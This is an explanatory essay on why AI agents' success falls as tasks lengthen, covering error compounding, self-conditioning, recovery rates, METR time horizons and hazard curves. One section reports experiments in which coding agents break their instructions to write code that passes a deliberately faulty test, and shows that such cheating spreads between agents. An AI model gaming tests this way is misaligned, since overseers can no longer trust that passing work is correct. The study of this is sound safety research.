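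So the disagreement is about how often a token leaves the tree, which happens only if no continuation could make the answer right. In a chain of thought, a model can write a wrong number and correct it two lines later, so a mistake before the final answer rarely makes a correct answer impossible. Estimating e by counting ordinary mistakes therefore gives a figure that is far too high.

A question can also have many correct long answers. *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed* includes the objection that the probability of matching any particular long text falls exponentially simply because the text has many tokens. Text that drifts away from the model's training data can still be coherent and true.

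Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, argue that most of the risk comes from a few "key" tokens, such as factual claims and logical connectives, because grammar and context nearly determine the rest. If k of the n tokens are key,

P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)ᵏ × (1 − e_non)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

Suppose key tokens fail 1% of the time and other tokens never fail. If the number of key tokens, k, equals the square root of the answer's length, n, a 10,000-token answer has 100 key tokens and is correct 37% of the time. If k stops growing at some length, accuracy stops falling there too. But if key tokens are a fixed 9% of the text, the same answer has 900 of them, and accuracy is 0.01% and still decays exponentially with length. Arbuzov and colleagues cite the 9% figure from measurements of natural text, while the slower growth of k is their hypothesis. Those measurements counted tokens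 that depend on distant context, which may not be the tokens where a mistake makes the whole answer wrong. They acknowledge that nobody has yet measured k and the error rates of both key and other tokens on a single benchmark.

On some repetitive tasks, accuracy falls faster than LeCun's formula predicts. *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a sharp drop in accuracy at lengths of roughly 10 to 300 items, far below the limits of the context window. Its statistical model reproduces the drop by linking the correctness of every pair of positions, and gives the exponential curve again without those links. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, propose that small errors in the attention mechanism, which determines how much each earlier token counts, add up until they cross a threshold and the language model picks a wrong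 token. Their formula, whose two parameters are a noise rate and the number of plausible wrong tokens, fits the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 and DeepSeek R1 on many tasks, but not all.

Errors that make later errors more likely can't cause such a drop, because they don't change the chance that a run has no errors at all. The failure rate must be rising with length even in runs that have had no errors so far.

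### The running-sum experiments

Sinha and colleagues used their running-sum task to separate the effect of task length from the effect of earlier mistakes. The task needs neither knowledge nor planning, because the prompt contains the whole dictionary and each turn names the next words. The model only has to look up the words' numbers and add them.

The first test gave seven Qwen3 and Gemma3 models, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, one word per turn and allowed no written reasoning. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn. By turn 15, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. A model with a constant 99% accuracy per turn would not reach that point until turn 69.

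The accuracy of individual turns also fell as runs went on. Sinha and colleagues counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong, so inherited errors can't explain the fall. The two remaining explanations were that models may get worse as the context gets longer, or because it contains their own mistakes, which Sinha and colleagues call *self-conditioning*.

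Replays with rewritten histories separate the effect of length from the effect of past mistakes. Even after a fully correct history, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at turn 1, which is the effect of length. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers in the history rose, which is the effect of past mistakes. This evidence is causal because the researchers chose the mistakes and kept the length the same. However, randomly planted mistakes may affect a model differently from its own.

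Using larger models did not remove the effect of earlier errors. Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, which all have more than 200 billion parameters, were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, but they still got worse as the share of wrong answers in it rose. Sinha and colleagues suggest that this comes from the same ability that lets models learn from examples in a prompt. A model trained to produce the most likely continuation of a text will tend to follow a series of mistakes with another mistake.

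Self-conditioning can't explain the short horizons, though, because only runs without mistakes count toward them. Qwen3-32B's failure by turn 15 must come from its error rate when the history contains no mistakes. Self-conditioning matters when a task tolerates some errors or the system has a chance to repair them, because the history then contains mistakes.

Qwen3's thinking models, trained with reinforcement learning to reason before answering, did not self-condition. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues offer two possible reasons. The training may reward completing the task more than producing a likely continuation, and the software deletes the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model approaches each turn afresh. The reasoning they inspected did not refer back to earlier answers. Ordinary models asked to reason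 step by step still got worse as the history filled with mistakes.

Showing a model only its most recent turns also helped. This works for a running sum because the last total contains everything the next step needs. A hospital agent shown only its most recent turns might no longer have the definition of the target.

Written reasoning also greatly increased how many words a model could add up in one turn. DeepSeek-V3 failed at a handful without reasoning, while DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model built on it, managed more than 100. GPT-5 managed 2,176 words at 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet, 384 for Grok 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These are all 2025 models, and current ones can probably do much more. A model could in principle learn to add a list of numbers in parallel rather than in order, so Sinha and colleagues repeated the test with products of 2 × 2 matrices, which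 are harder to compute in parallel. Without reasoning, no model could reliably multiply even two matrices, and reasoning again helped a lot.

### Do agents' errors cluster?

Agents' errors cluster, but showing that one error causes the next is much harder. Sinha and colleagues read notes on failed runs from three agent benchmarks and judged that between 20% and 48% of the failures resembled self-conditioning, for example because the agent kept repeating an unsuccessful search. They did not check how often successful runs contained similar repetition.

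Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, used step-by-step human labels of agents' work on software repositories and in computer terminals. These are the chances that the next step is wrong:

| Setting | After a correct step | After a wrong step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Software repositories | 3.0% | 40.4% |
| Computer terminals | 5.3% | 58.1% |

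Differences in difficulty could produce much of this pattern. Suppose nine runs in ten are easy, with a 1% error rate at every step, and one in ten is hard, with a 40% rate. Steps within a run are independent. Across all the runs combined, the next step is wrong 3.5% of the time after a correct step and 33% of the time after a wrong one, about nine times as often, even though one error has no effect on the next. Wang and colleagues give the same warning about edits by the coding system SWE-agent, running GPT-4. These eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time overall but only 57.2% of the time after a failed edit, and the failed edits may have been the hard ones.

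*Capable but Unreliable* (Lee, 2026) removes that problem by comparing steps within the same run. It uses runs from Toolathlon, a benchmark on which 22 models each tried 108 office and software tasks three times, and keeps only the pairs of model and task with both successes and failures. Lee defined the usual path for each task as the set of tools that more than half of the successful runs used, excluding runs by the tested model's family. After a call to a tool outside that set, the next call was 22.7 percentage points more likely to be outside it too, compared with a baseline rate of 18.1%. The estimate uses 35,045 pairs of consecutive calls and adjusts for each run's general tendency to leave the path.

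Lee calls this a causal mechanism, and Wang and colleagues accept it as support for causal claims. It is better evidence than pooled rates but weaker than Sinha and colleagues' experiment, because nobody made the agents leave the path. A difficult stretch of a run can cause several unusual calls in a row. An unusual tool may also need several consecutive calls, for instance to page through search results, and calling it need not be a mistake. Lee concedes in the limitations section that some unobserved feature of a run could cause both closer adherence to the path and success.

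The two kinds of study also seem to disagree about when runs go wrong. Lee found no clear difference in tool use between successful and failed runs until after the halfway point, and concluded that agents drift gradually. In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) labelled 1,184 failed runs by coding agents and put the decisive error at a median of step 7, in runs with a median length of 27 steps. Both can be right, because Lee's measure uses only tool names. In one of Zhao and colleagues' examples, a command to enter a project directory failed without an error message at step 2, and the agent then built a whole website in the wrong place. Its commands would have looked normal until step 23, when the version-control program reported that there was no project there. Failure may also cause part of the late difference Lee found, since a run that stops making progress never reaches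 the last tools on the path.

### Spread between agents

An agent that reads another agent's work can copy the mistakes in it, even if the two have separate tasks. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested this with deliberate rule-breaking. Agents wrote code for problems in which one test was faulty. They could submit correct code that failed the test, report the fault, or break their instructions by writing code to pass the faulty test. Agents in a team could read a record of their teammates' code, and Vaid varied what the record contained.

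| Model | Cheated with no accepted cheat in the record | Cheated with one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% |

Claude Opus 5.5 never copied a cheat. In all 84 cases where it saw an accepted one, it reported the faulty test instead.

Rejecting cheats did not stop other agents from copying them. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats. Of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the record, nearly always marked as rejected, 59 cheated too. Labels still had some effect. When a cheat had been accepted, adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%. A system that catches a bad output should therefore also prevent other agents from seeing it.

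The effect carried over to a new problem when the conversation continued. Although the new problem's record was empty, the cheating rate was 70% among agents whose first problem had shown them an accepted cheat and 32% among those whose first record had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%. As in the running-sum task, removing the history removed most of the effect.

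Vaid also built networks of 256 agents and planted one cheater in each network. Each agent could see the work of six neighbours. On the first problem, cheating rose from 11% of agents to 30% over three rounds, but it reached only 12% when planted honest agents posted warnings. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. This comparison is partly observational, since most of the cheating neighbours were not planted. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so cheating does not always spread.

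These rates probably don't apply to honest errors, which are less likely to spread than shortcuts. Other agents can copy a cheat to pass an otherwise impossible test, but copying a misread column from one hospital's return wouldn't help the other lookups. If the ministry's 40 lookups shared a log and one answered "met" for a missing return without being caught, the others might do the same, and the formula for independent errors would badly underestimate the chance of many wrong entries.

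### A model with recovery

The recovery model from Wang and colleagues has three states. A *clean* run contains no error. A *contaminated* run contains an error that the system could still remove. A *failed* run can't succeed any more. At each step, the run moves between states with these probabilities:

| From | To clean | To contaminated | To failed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clean | 1 − q | q | 0 |
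| Contaminated | r | 1 − r − b | b |
| Failed | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Here q is the chance that a step introduces an error, r is the chance that a contaminated run loses its error, and b is the chance that the error becomes irreversible. If K is the matrix of these nine entries, the first row of Kᴺ gives the chances that a run starting clean will be clean, contaminated or failed after N steps. The run's chance of survival is the sum of the first two.

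With Wang and colleagues' illustrative rates, q = 3% and b = 5%, the matrix shows how quickly the benefit of further recovery shrinks:

| Recovery rate r | Survives 100 steps | Clean after 100 steps | Average steps until failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 11% | 5% | 53 |
| 5% | 31% | 23% | 87 |
| 10% | 44% | 36% | 120 |
| 25% | 64% | 58% | 220 |
| 50% | 77% | 73% | 387 |

The last column is (q + r + b) / (q × b). Raising recovery from zero to 5% per step nearly triples survival, to about 31%. Halving the error rate q without any recovery would do the same. Which change is easier depends on the system, but an engineer who looks only at step accuracy would never consider adding recovery.

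With r = 0, the chance of a clean run is (1 − q)ᴺ, which is LeCun's formula. With r = 25%, survival still falls exponentially in the end, but at about 0.5% per step instead of 3%. As long as some errors become irreversible, recovery slows the decay but doesn't stop it. If b = 0, the chance of being clean levels off at r / (q + r), or 89% with these numbers. A chain of thought comes close to this case if the model can take back any step before it answers, but an agent that sends messages and deletes files does not.

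The model leaves out self-conditioning, because it puts a run with ten errors in the same contaminated state as a run with one. An extension could let r fall, or b rise, as the number of errors grows.

### Measuring the three rates

q is the simplest of the three to measure. It is the node failure rate of a step in a clean run, so we can measure it by replaying the step from a correct state. Rahman and colleagues' failure rate of 3.0% after a correct step is only a rough substitute, because an error from, say, ten steps earlier can still be in the files even if the previous step was correct.

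An engineer can measure r by planting an error in a run and counting the steps until it is gone, but it is hard to tell when it is gone. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) injected faults into agents' tools and compared each run's final state with the one the same model reached without the fault. This avoids counting a model as failing to recover when it couldn't do the task even without the fault. Runs without faults can also end differently by chance, so Kraishan compared such runs with each other as a baseline. This method gives the share of runs that recover, but measuring r also requires the number of steps they took to recover.

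When an agent operates a computer, the screen may look right while something behind it is still wrong. *Lost in Recovery* (Bang, Park and colleagues, 2026) therefore counts a recovery only if the visible screen matches the earlier state and the system responds to further actions as it did then.

A bad scoring rule can fix r at zero before the experiment starts. *Invocation-Level Reliability of Tool-Using Agents* (Noorain, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) tested small open models on chains of tool calls in which each tool turned one number into another by a hidden formula. Once a model had a wrong number, it had no way to work out the right one. Recovery was scored by exact match with the reference run, and the models recovered in 0 of 580 opportunities. A model that was good at correcting itself would have scored the same. A statistical model fitted to these data still gave estimates with little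 uncertainty of how much damage an error did, although the scoring rule had already fixed the true value.

Noorain and colleagues then rescored the same outputs by whether each call was right for the number the model actually had. On chains of six calls, most of the gap between Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy with a correct history (57%) and with its own history (18%) was due to inherited error rather than self-conditioning. After a mistake, the model's chance of making the right call for its current number was only about 15% lower than on a clean history. For a second model, ALLaM-2-7B, it was about 32% lower. Both estimates have wide margins of error.

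Estimating b requires someone to decide when a run became hopeless. Zhao and colleagues' annotators marked the point in each failed run after which they saw no further correct repair. In the median run, that point came one step after the decisive error, but in 44% of runs it came three or more steps after, and in 20% more than ten. The three-state model can't produce such a spread because it gives a contaminated run the same chance of leaving that state at every step. Since 39% of these runs were lost immediately, only about 23% should have lasted three steps or more under the model, and fewer than 1% more than ten. Some errors are evidently fatal at once while others stay harmless for a long time, so a single b summarizes both poorly.

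*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) fits chains with more states to records of agents' runs. It treats the results as meaningful only if the data pass a test of the central assumption, that the next state depends on the current one and not on how the run got there.

### When checking leads to recovery

With r = 25% and b = 5%, the system would remove five errors in six before they became irreversible. The real agents in Rahman and colleagues' data did worse, and only 30.5% of runs with a first mistake went on to solve the task. Software agents did so 72% of the time and terminal agents 19%, although in 76% of cases the software agents overlooked the mistake when reasoning. Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference to feedback. Software agents can see from a failing test that something is wrong and from a passing test that the repair worked. The terminal agents usually noticed their mistakes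 but had no comparable way to confirm a fix. The two groups also did different tasks, so feedback may not be the whole explanation.

Without feedback, agents rarely notice their own mistakes. When nothing was visibly broken, they noticed their first mistake in about one run in seven. Asking a model to check its work doesn't reliably help. Sinha and colleagues told models to recompute the whole running total before each turn. Gemma3 models did better at first, but the checks used up their context, and their accuracy then collapsed sooner. Qwen3's thinking models barely improved, partly because they made arithmetic mistakes while checking. In a review of earlier work, Wang and colleagues also found that models that reconsider their reasoning with no new information sometimes make it worse, while outside feedback or answering questions separately can improve it.

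A check also has to produce a signal that the agent will act on. Wang and colleagues report that agents in Kraishan's experiments flagged 91% of explicit tool errors but only 59% of wrong values that looked plausible. A lookup node that reads the wrong column gets a plausible value. Agents often fail to act on clear signals too. In Zhao and colleagues' data, about three-quarters of both successful and failed runs contained a visible sign of an error. Among the runs with such a sign, agents responded to at least one before it was too late in 92% of the successful runs, compared with 37% of the failed runs. The signs in the successful runs may have been easier to understand, so better responses alone might not close that gap. Successful runs were not simply free of errors, since 71% of them had recovered from at least one.

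A check can come too late to save a run. Zhao and colleagues found that failed runs became unrecoverable at a median of step 12, while the first visible sign of failure came at a median of step 16. They also had a separate model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, read unfinished runs and judge whether they were already lost. Its alarms were correct 82% of the time, but it caught at most 29% of lost runs and flagged fewer than 9% of failures before they became unrecoverable. It did better when it could see the task's requirements, which suggests that a checker needs these as well as the agent's actions.

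Repairs can go wrong too. In about a quarter of Zhao and colleagues' failed runs, the agent detected a problem but kept trying to fix the wrong cause, for a median of 21 further steps. Successful recoveries took a median of five steps, so a limit on repair attempts would probably save a lot of computing. Repeating an action can also do damage that the original error didn't. Wang and colleagues cite UndoBench, a 2026 test in which agents received no confirmation of an action that had succeeded. Retrying the action duplicated its effects in 53% of trials.

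## How success falls as tasks get longer

The three-state model requires a count of steps, but most real work has no agreed count. METR measures a task's length by the time a skilled person needs to complete it. With this measure, the failure rate is a rate per minute of human time, regardless of how long the agent takes, which is usually much less.

### METR's time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines a system's *50% time horizon* as the time people typically take on tasks that the system completes half the time. METR's Time Horizon 1.1 suite has 228 tasks, which take people from a second to more than 20 hours. Most involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and a program marks each attempt pass or fail.

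According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, professionals with about five years' experience make timed attempts at most of the tasks. METR takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, which gives one very slow attempt less weight than an ordinary average would. Where it has no reliable time, it uses an expert's estimate or the time from a quality check.

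Each AI system then attempts each task several times, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the human time, h is the 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls. Solving for the length at which the system succeeds with probability p gives

t = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

The 80% horizon is therefore h × (1/4)^(1/β), which is a quarter of the 50% horizon when β = 1. In the original study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon was 15 minutes, almost exactly a quarter of its 50% horizon of 59 minutes.

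METR treats 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, rather than as one long task, because many people or model calls could divide the problems between them. By this rule, the ministry's list of 40 hospitals is only a few minutes long, although getting the whole list right is much harder than getting one lookup right. Time horizons are meant for work where each step depends on earlier ones, such as debugging a system in which every fix exposes a new problem.

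The first four rows below come from METR's announcement of Time Horizon 1.1 (2026) and the last from Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*:

| Model | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 (first version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 h 46 min |
| GPT-5 | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min |
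| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

In March 2026 METR corrected a fitting mistake that had raised recent models' horizons, so the figures for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 are probably a little too high. METR cares more about the trend than any single figure, and since 2023 the longest horizon has doubled about every 131 days.

The intervals are so wide for the strongest models because METR was running out of hard tasks. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, and METR timed people on five of those. None takes longer than 30 hours. A few tasks can therefore change the result a lot. METR's note on modelling assumptions (2026) shows that leaving out the public tasks cuts Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to just over 7, mostly because that model did very well on a handful of public research-engineering tasks. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview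 in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this suite.

In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, which added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but models remain weaker at tasks that require judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). For example, when models had to design new evaluations for METR, its staff considered none of the evaluations useful.

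The human times are noisy too. METR's analysis suggests that 80% of its estimated times are within a factor of four of the true length. Correcting for the noise might lower the best models' horizons by around 30%, though METR can't rule out anything from no change to a 60% cut. METR also ignores people's failed attempts. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) estimates that counting them would raise horizons by 28 to 47%, and finds that doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. So the horizons are good evidence of how fast systems are improving, but a rather poor guide to how long a task a given system can handle.

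### Three curves for the same results

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simpler curve than METR's. If an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human time, its success rate halves with every h minutes of length, just as a radioactive substance halves in every half-life:

P(success) = 0.5^(t/h)

An agent with a 50% horizon of one hour has a constant hazard rate of about 1.2% per minute. This is the product law with minutes in place of steps. An agent with a 50% chance of finishing Monday's work has a 25% chance of finishing both Monday's and Tuesday's. Under the formula, the 80% horizon is 0.32 times the 50% horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's ratio was 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise.

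People did better on long tasks than this curve predicts. About half of human attempts succeeded on tasks of 1.5 hours, and more than 20% succeeded on tasks of 12 hours. Ord compares this with a prediction of 6.25%, which comes from halving the success rate each time the task length doubles. With a constant hazard and a half-life of 1.5 hours, the success rate halves every 1.5 hours and falls to 0.4% at 12 hours, so people beat the constant-hazard curve by far more than Ord's essay suggests.

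Hamilton (2026), in *Peto's paradox and the future of AI agents*, fitted a Weibull curve, a standard choice for risks that change with age. Written in terms of the 50% horizon, it is

P(success) = 0.5^((t/h)^κ)

The shape parameter κ determines how the hazard changes with length. The hazard is constant when κ = 1, which gives Ord's curve, falls when κ is below 1, and rises when κ is above 1.

Here is what the curves imply for a system with a one-hour 50% horizon:

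| Curve | 80% horizon | Success at 10 minutes | Success at 4 hours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exponential | 19 minutes | 89% | 6% |
| Logistic, β = 1 | 15 minutes | 86% | 20% |
| Weibull, κ = 0.82 | 15 minutes | 85% | 12% |
| Weibull, κ = 0.6 | 9 minutes | 79% | 20% |
| Weibull, κ = 0.37 | 3 minutes | 70% | 31% |

With κ = 0.82, the Weibull curve has the same 80% horizon as the logistic one. The two curves are then almost identical at 10 minutes but differ substantially at four hours. For a given 50% horizon, a lower κ means more successes on long tasks but more failures on short ones.

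Hamilton found κ below 1 for every AI model and for people, with the leading models between about 0.6 and 0.9 and people at about 0.37. Hamilton saw no correlation between κ and model size. Larger models had a lower hazard overall, but it did not fall any faster with length. The web version of Ord's essay similarly argues that if the 50% and 80% horizons double at the same rate, as METR's roughly do, then improvement must be lowering the hazard by the same factor at every length.

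Hamilton's Weibull curve fit better for seven models, and METR's logistic curve fit better for the other seven. METR later tested a range of curves on task families it had left out of the fitting. A logistic curve with one slope shared by all models predicted best. Several others, including the Weibull, did about as well as METR's usual curve.

Hamilton's analysis persuaded Ord to abandon the assumption of a constant hazard rate. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, written in February 2026, Ord concludes that agents' hazard rates probably fall as a task continues. Ord was convinced because κ was significantly below 1 for every model. A better fit alone would not have been enough, since a curve with an extra parameter always fits at least as well. Ord slightly prefers the Weibull curve to the logistic one because it seems more plausible before considering the data, but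 acknowledges that the data are not enough to choose between them.

The hazard also falls under the logistic curve unless β is above 1. With β = 1, the hazard at length t is 1/(h + t), which halves between the start and the 50% horizon. So Hamilton's result does not depend on using the Weibull formula.

### Does a run get safer as it goes on?

We can't tell from METR's data whether Hamilton is right to read the falling hazard as a sign that agents get better over time by overcoming problems. The hazard is calculated by comparing success on different tasks, such as one-hour tasks and two-hour tasks. Each task has one length, and the curves include only whether each run passed or failed, not how it was going halfway through.

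Suppose half of all tasks are easy, with a 0.1% chance of failure at each step, and half are hard, with a 5% chance. These rates never change during a run.

| Steps completed | Runs still succeeding | Share of those on hard tasks | Average hazard at the next step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 100% | 50% | 2.6% |
| 25 | 63% | 22% | 1.2% |
| 50 | 51% | 7% | 0.5% |
| 100 | 46% | 0.7% | 0.1% |

The average hazard falls from 2.6% to about 0.5% after 50 steps because most runs on hard tasks have failed by then, and the remaining runs are mostly on easy ones. The 0.5% is a fair forecast for a run when all we know is that it has lasted 50 steps. But no task has become any safer, and a run on a hard task still has a 5% chance of failing at the next step.

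Ord had already described this effect in a footnote to his 2025 essay, where he noted that averaging tasks with different constant hazards makes the overall hazard appear to fall. The human curve could show the same effect, since it pools people of different ability. People may recover from mistakes better than models do, but Hamilton's 0.37 is therefore weak evidence of it.

In *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026) used agents' repeated attempts at the same tasks to study whether programs designed to predict an agent's failure detect a run going wrong or only recognise a hard task. They measured prediction with AUROC, the chance that a predictor gives a randomly chosen failed run a higher risk score than a randomly chosen successful one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

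In one example, an agent solved one Django programming task in nine of ten attempts and another in one of ten. A predictor that assigns every attempt its task's failure rate scores 0.90 across the 20 attempts, even though it uses no information about individual attempts. Among attempts at the same task, it scores 0.5 because it assigns them all the same risk.

The same thing happened on 80,036 runs of the coding system SWE-agent. A predictor given only each model's failure rate on each task scored 0.945 overall but 0.5, which is chance, within a task. Predictors that used data from the run itself scored 0.543 within a task after five turns and 0.653 after twenty. For a stronger coding model, Qwen3-Coder-480B, they stayed at chance for all twenty turns. In another collection of runs, covering 17 models, about 70% of the variation in outcomes was between model-task pairs rather than between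 attempts by the same model at the same task.

These results show that the conditions for the mixture effect are present on a large scale, though they don't measure how the hazard changes during a run. METR's own runs look similar. METR estimated GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes at the time. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, the model always succeeded on about a third of the tasks, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

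Human time is also an uneven scale of difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) estimated from data how hard tasks of each length are for AI, instead of assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. They found that difficulty barely rose between 2 and 30 minutes and then climbed again. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. A curve of success against human time will show a low hazard between 2 and 30 minutes even if an agent's reliability doesn't change during a run.

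Ruiqi Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that any logistic curve with β of 1 or less could come from tasks that each have a constant hazard. The same curve could also come from tasks whose hazard rises during the run, as it would if an agent's earlier mistakes made later ones more likely (self-conditioning), so the curve alone can't distinguish the two. In one of Zhao's simulations, a Weibull fit gave κ = 0.53 even though every task had a constant hazard.

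Repeated runs contain information that the curve lacks. If a task's hazard is constant, the chance that two separate runs both succeed equals the chance that one run would succeed at twice the length. If the hazard falls during the task, two successes are like one run at more than twice the length, and if it rises, at less than twice. In general, with a shape parameter k for the hazard inside each task,

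P(both runs succeed at length t) = P(one run succeeds at length 2^(1/k) × t)

On a logistic curve with β = 0.8, two runs of the same task at the 50% horizon both succeed 33% of the time if the hazard falls within each task (k = 0.8), 36% if it is constant and 43% if it rises (k = 2). The curve for single runs is the same in all three cases.

Zhao applied this test to METR's data and found no model whose hazard clearly fell within tasks. For the five strongest models in the older release, two runs both succeeded about as often as a single run succeeded on tasks roughly 1.2 to 1.35 times as long, which suggests a rising hazard. In the newer release, the result depended on the source of the human times. When only tasks with measured human times were included, none of the ten strongest models showed a clear rise.

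The test depends on assumptions that METR's data can't confirm. One is that runs of the same task are independent. If a shared fault in the test software makes several runs fail together, their agreement looks like a rising hazard. The test also treats a two-hour task as a one-hour task continued for another hour. If long tasks are harder than their human times suggest, k will exceed 1 without any change in the hazard during a run.

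A better experiment would run the same task many times at each of several lengths, for instance by stopping it at successive milestones. Planting errors in some runs would help separate differences in difficulty from self-conditioning and recovery. Until someone does this for realistic work, the falling hazard in METR's curves does not justify trusting an agent more in its tenth hour than in its first.

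### At 99% and above

Much useful work needs a success rate of 99% or more. Researchers can extend any of the curves that far, but the answers spread out quickly. These are the lengths that a system with a one-hour 50% horizon could handle:

| Curve | 99% horizon | 99.9% horizon |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exponential | 52 seconds | 5 seconds |
| Logistic, β = 1 | 36 seconds | 4 seconds |
| Weibull, κ = 0.82 | 21 seconds | 1.2 seconds |
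| Weibull, κ = 0.6 | 3 seconds | 0.07 seconds |

Near 50% success, the data include many successes and failures, and any sensible curve has to pass close to them. At 99%, only one run in a hundred fails, so the result depends mostly on which formula is chosen. For a task of length t much shorter than the 50% horizon h, the logistic curve's failure rate is roughly (t/h)^β and the Weibull's is roughly 0.69 × (t/h)^κ. The 99% horizon therefore depends on a small failure rate raised to the power 1/β or 1/κ, and a modest difference in the exponent becomes a large difference in length. For the curves fitted to METR's data, Ord puts the Weibull's 99% horizon at a twentieth of the logistic one, and Hamilton gets ratios of 10 and then 100 further into the tail.

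Even with the formula fixed, a few failures on easy tasks can change the estimated 99% horizon tenfold. METR's fit for Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 1 hour 10 minutes. METR then changed the data so that the model passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. This made the curve steeper, which raised the 80% horizon to over 2 hours but lowered the 50% horizon to 9 hours, even though the model's results had only improved. Extending the two fits to 99% gives about 20 seconds for the real data and nearly four minutes for the altered data, and neither is a credible estimate of what the model can reliably do.

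The choice of curve also affects forecasts. If horizons double every 131 days and the curve keeps its shape, the 99% horizon reaches any given length later than the 50% horizon does, by 2.2 years on the exponential curve, 2.4 years on the logistic curve with β = 1, and 3.7 years on the Weibull curve with κ = 0.6. METR expects horizons at higher reliability to follow a trend similar to those at 50% and 80%, but it doesn't publish a 99% figure.

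Measuring a 99% horizon directly would take a different kind of test. In a January 2026 note on the limits of time horizons, METR estimates that the test would need about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them broken or wrongly marked. If 2% of the tasks were impossible, no system could score above 98%, and every 99% horizon would come out as zero.

On 300 tasks of 36 seconds each, the logistic curve with β = 1 predicts three failures for the one-hour system. The Weibull with κ = 0.6 predicts 13, which is easy to distinguish from three. But the Weibull with κ = 0.82 predicts about five, and distinguishing that from three with reasonable confidence would take around 2,600 independent tasks. Hamilton estimates that distinguishing the curves at still higher reliability would take more than 10,000 to 20,000 tasks. Tasks from the same family tend to fail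 together, so variants of a few templates would provide much less evidence than the same number of independent tasks.

We can distinguish the formulas with fewer tasks if the tasks are long. At 16 hours, the logistic curve predicts that the one-hour system succeeds 6% of the time, while the Weibull with κ = 0.82 predicts 0.1%. In eighty tasks of that length, we would expect about five successes under the logistic curve and probably none under the Weibull. But we would learn little about the 99% horizon unless the same formula holds for tasks lasting from seconds to days. Hamilton doubts that it does, because short tasks are different in kind from long ones.

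The ministry can test its lookup node on a large sample of real monthly returns and put an upper bound on the failure rate at the one task length it cares about, so it doesn't need a curve that covers tasks lasting from seconds to days.

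## Voting and redundancy at each node

In October 2016 Christiano pointed out that combining agents to make them more capable also makes them less reliable, because one bad decision can ruin the overall result. Iterated amplification repeats this step, so even a tiny failure rate can eventually approach 100%. Reliability amplification is meant to bring the failure rate back down by using several copies of an agent for each decision.

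### Christiano's three-agent vote

Christiano stated the problem in terms of policies, where a policy is a rule for what an agent does in every situation. A benign policy never works against the user. A source of agents is *ε-close to a benign policy* if it behaves as though it supplies a benign agent with probability 1 − ε and an adversary with probability ε. Formally, some benign distribution over policies must lie within total variation distance ε of the source's distribution, so that no event differs in probability by more than ε between the two. The chance of drawing a bad agent, ε, doesn't depend on the question. A node failure rate is broader, since it includes honest mistakes and averages over easy and hard inputs.

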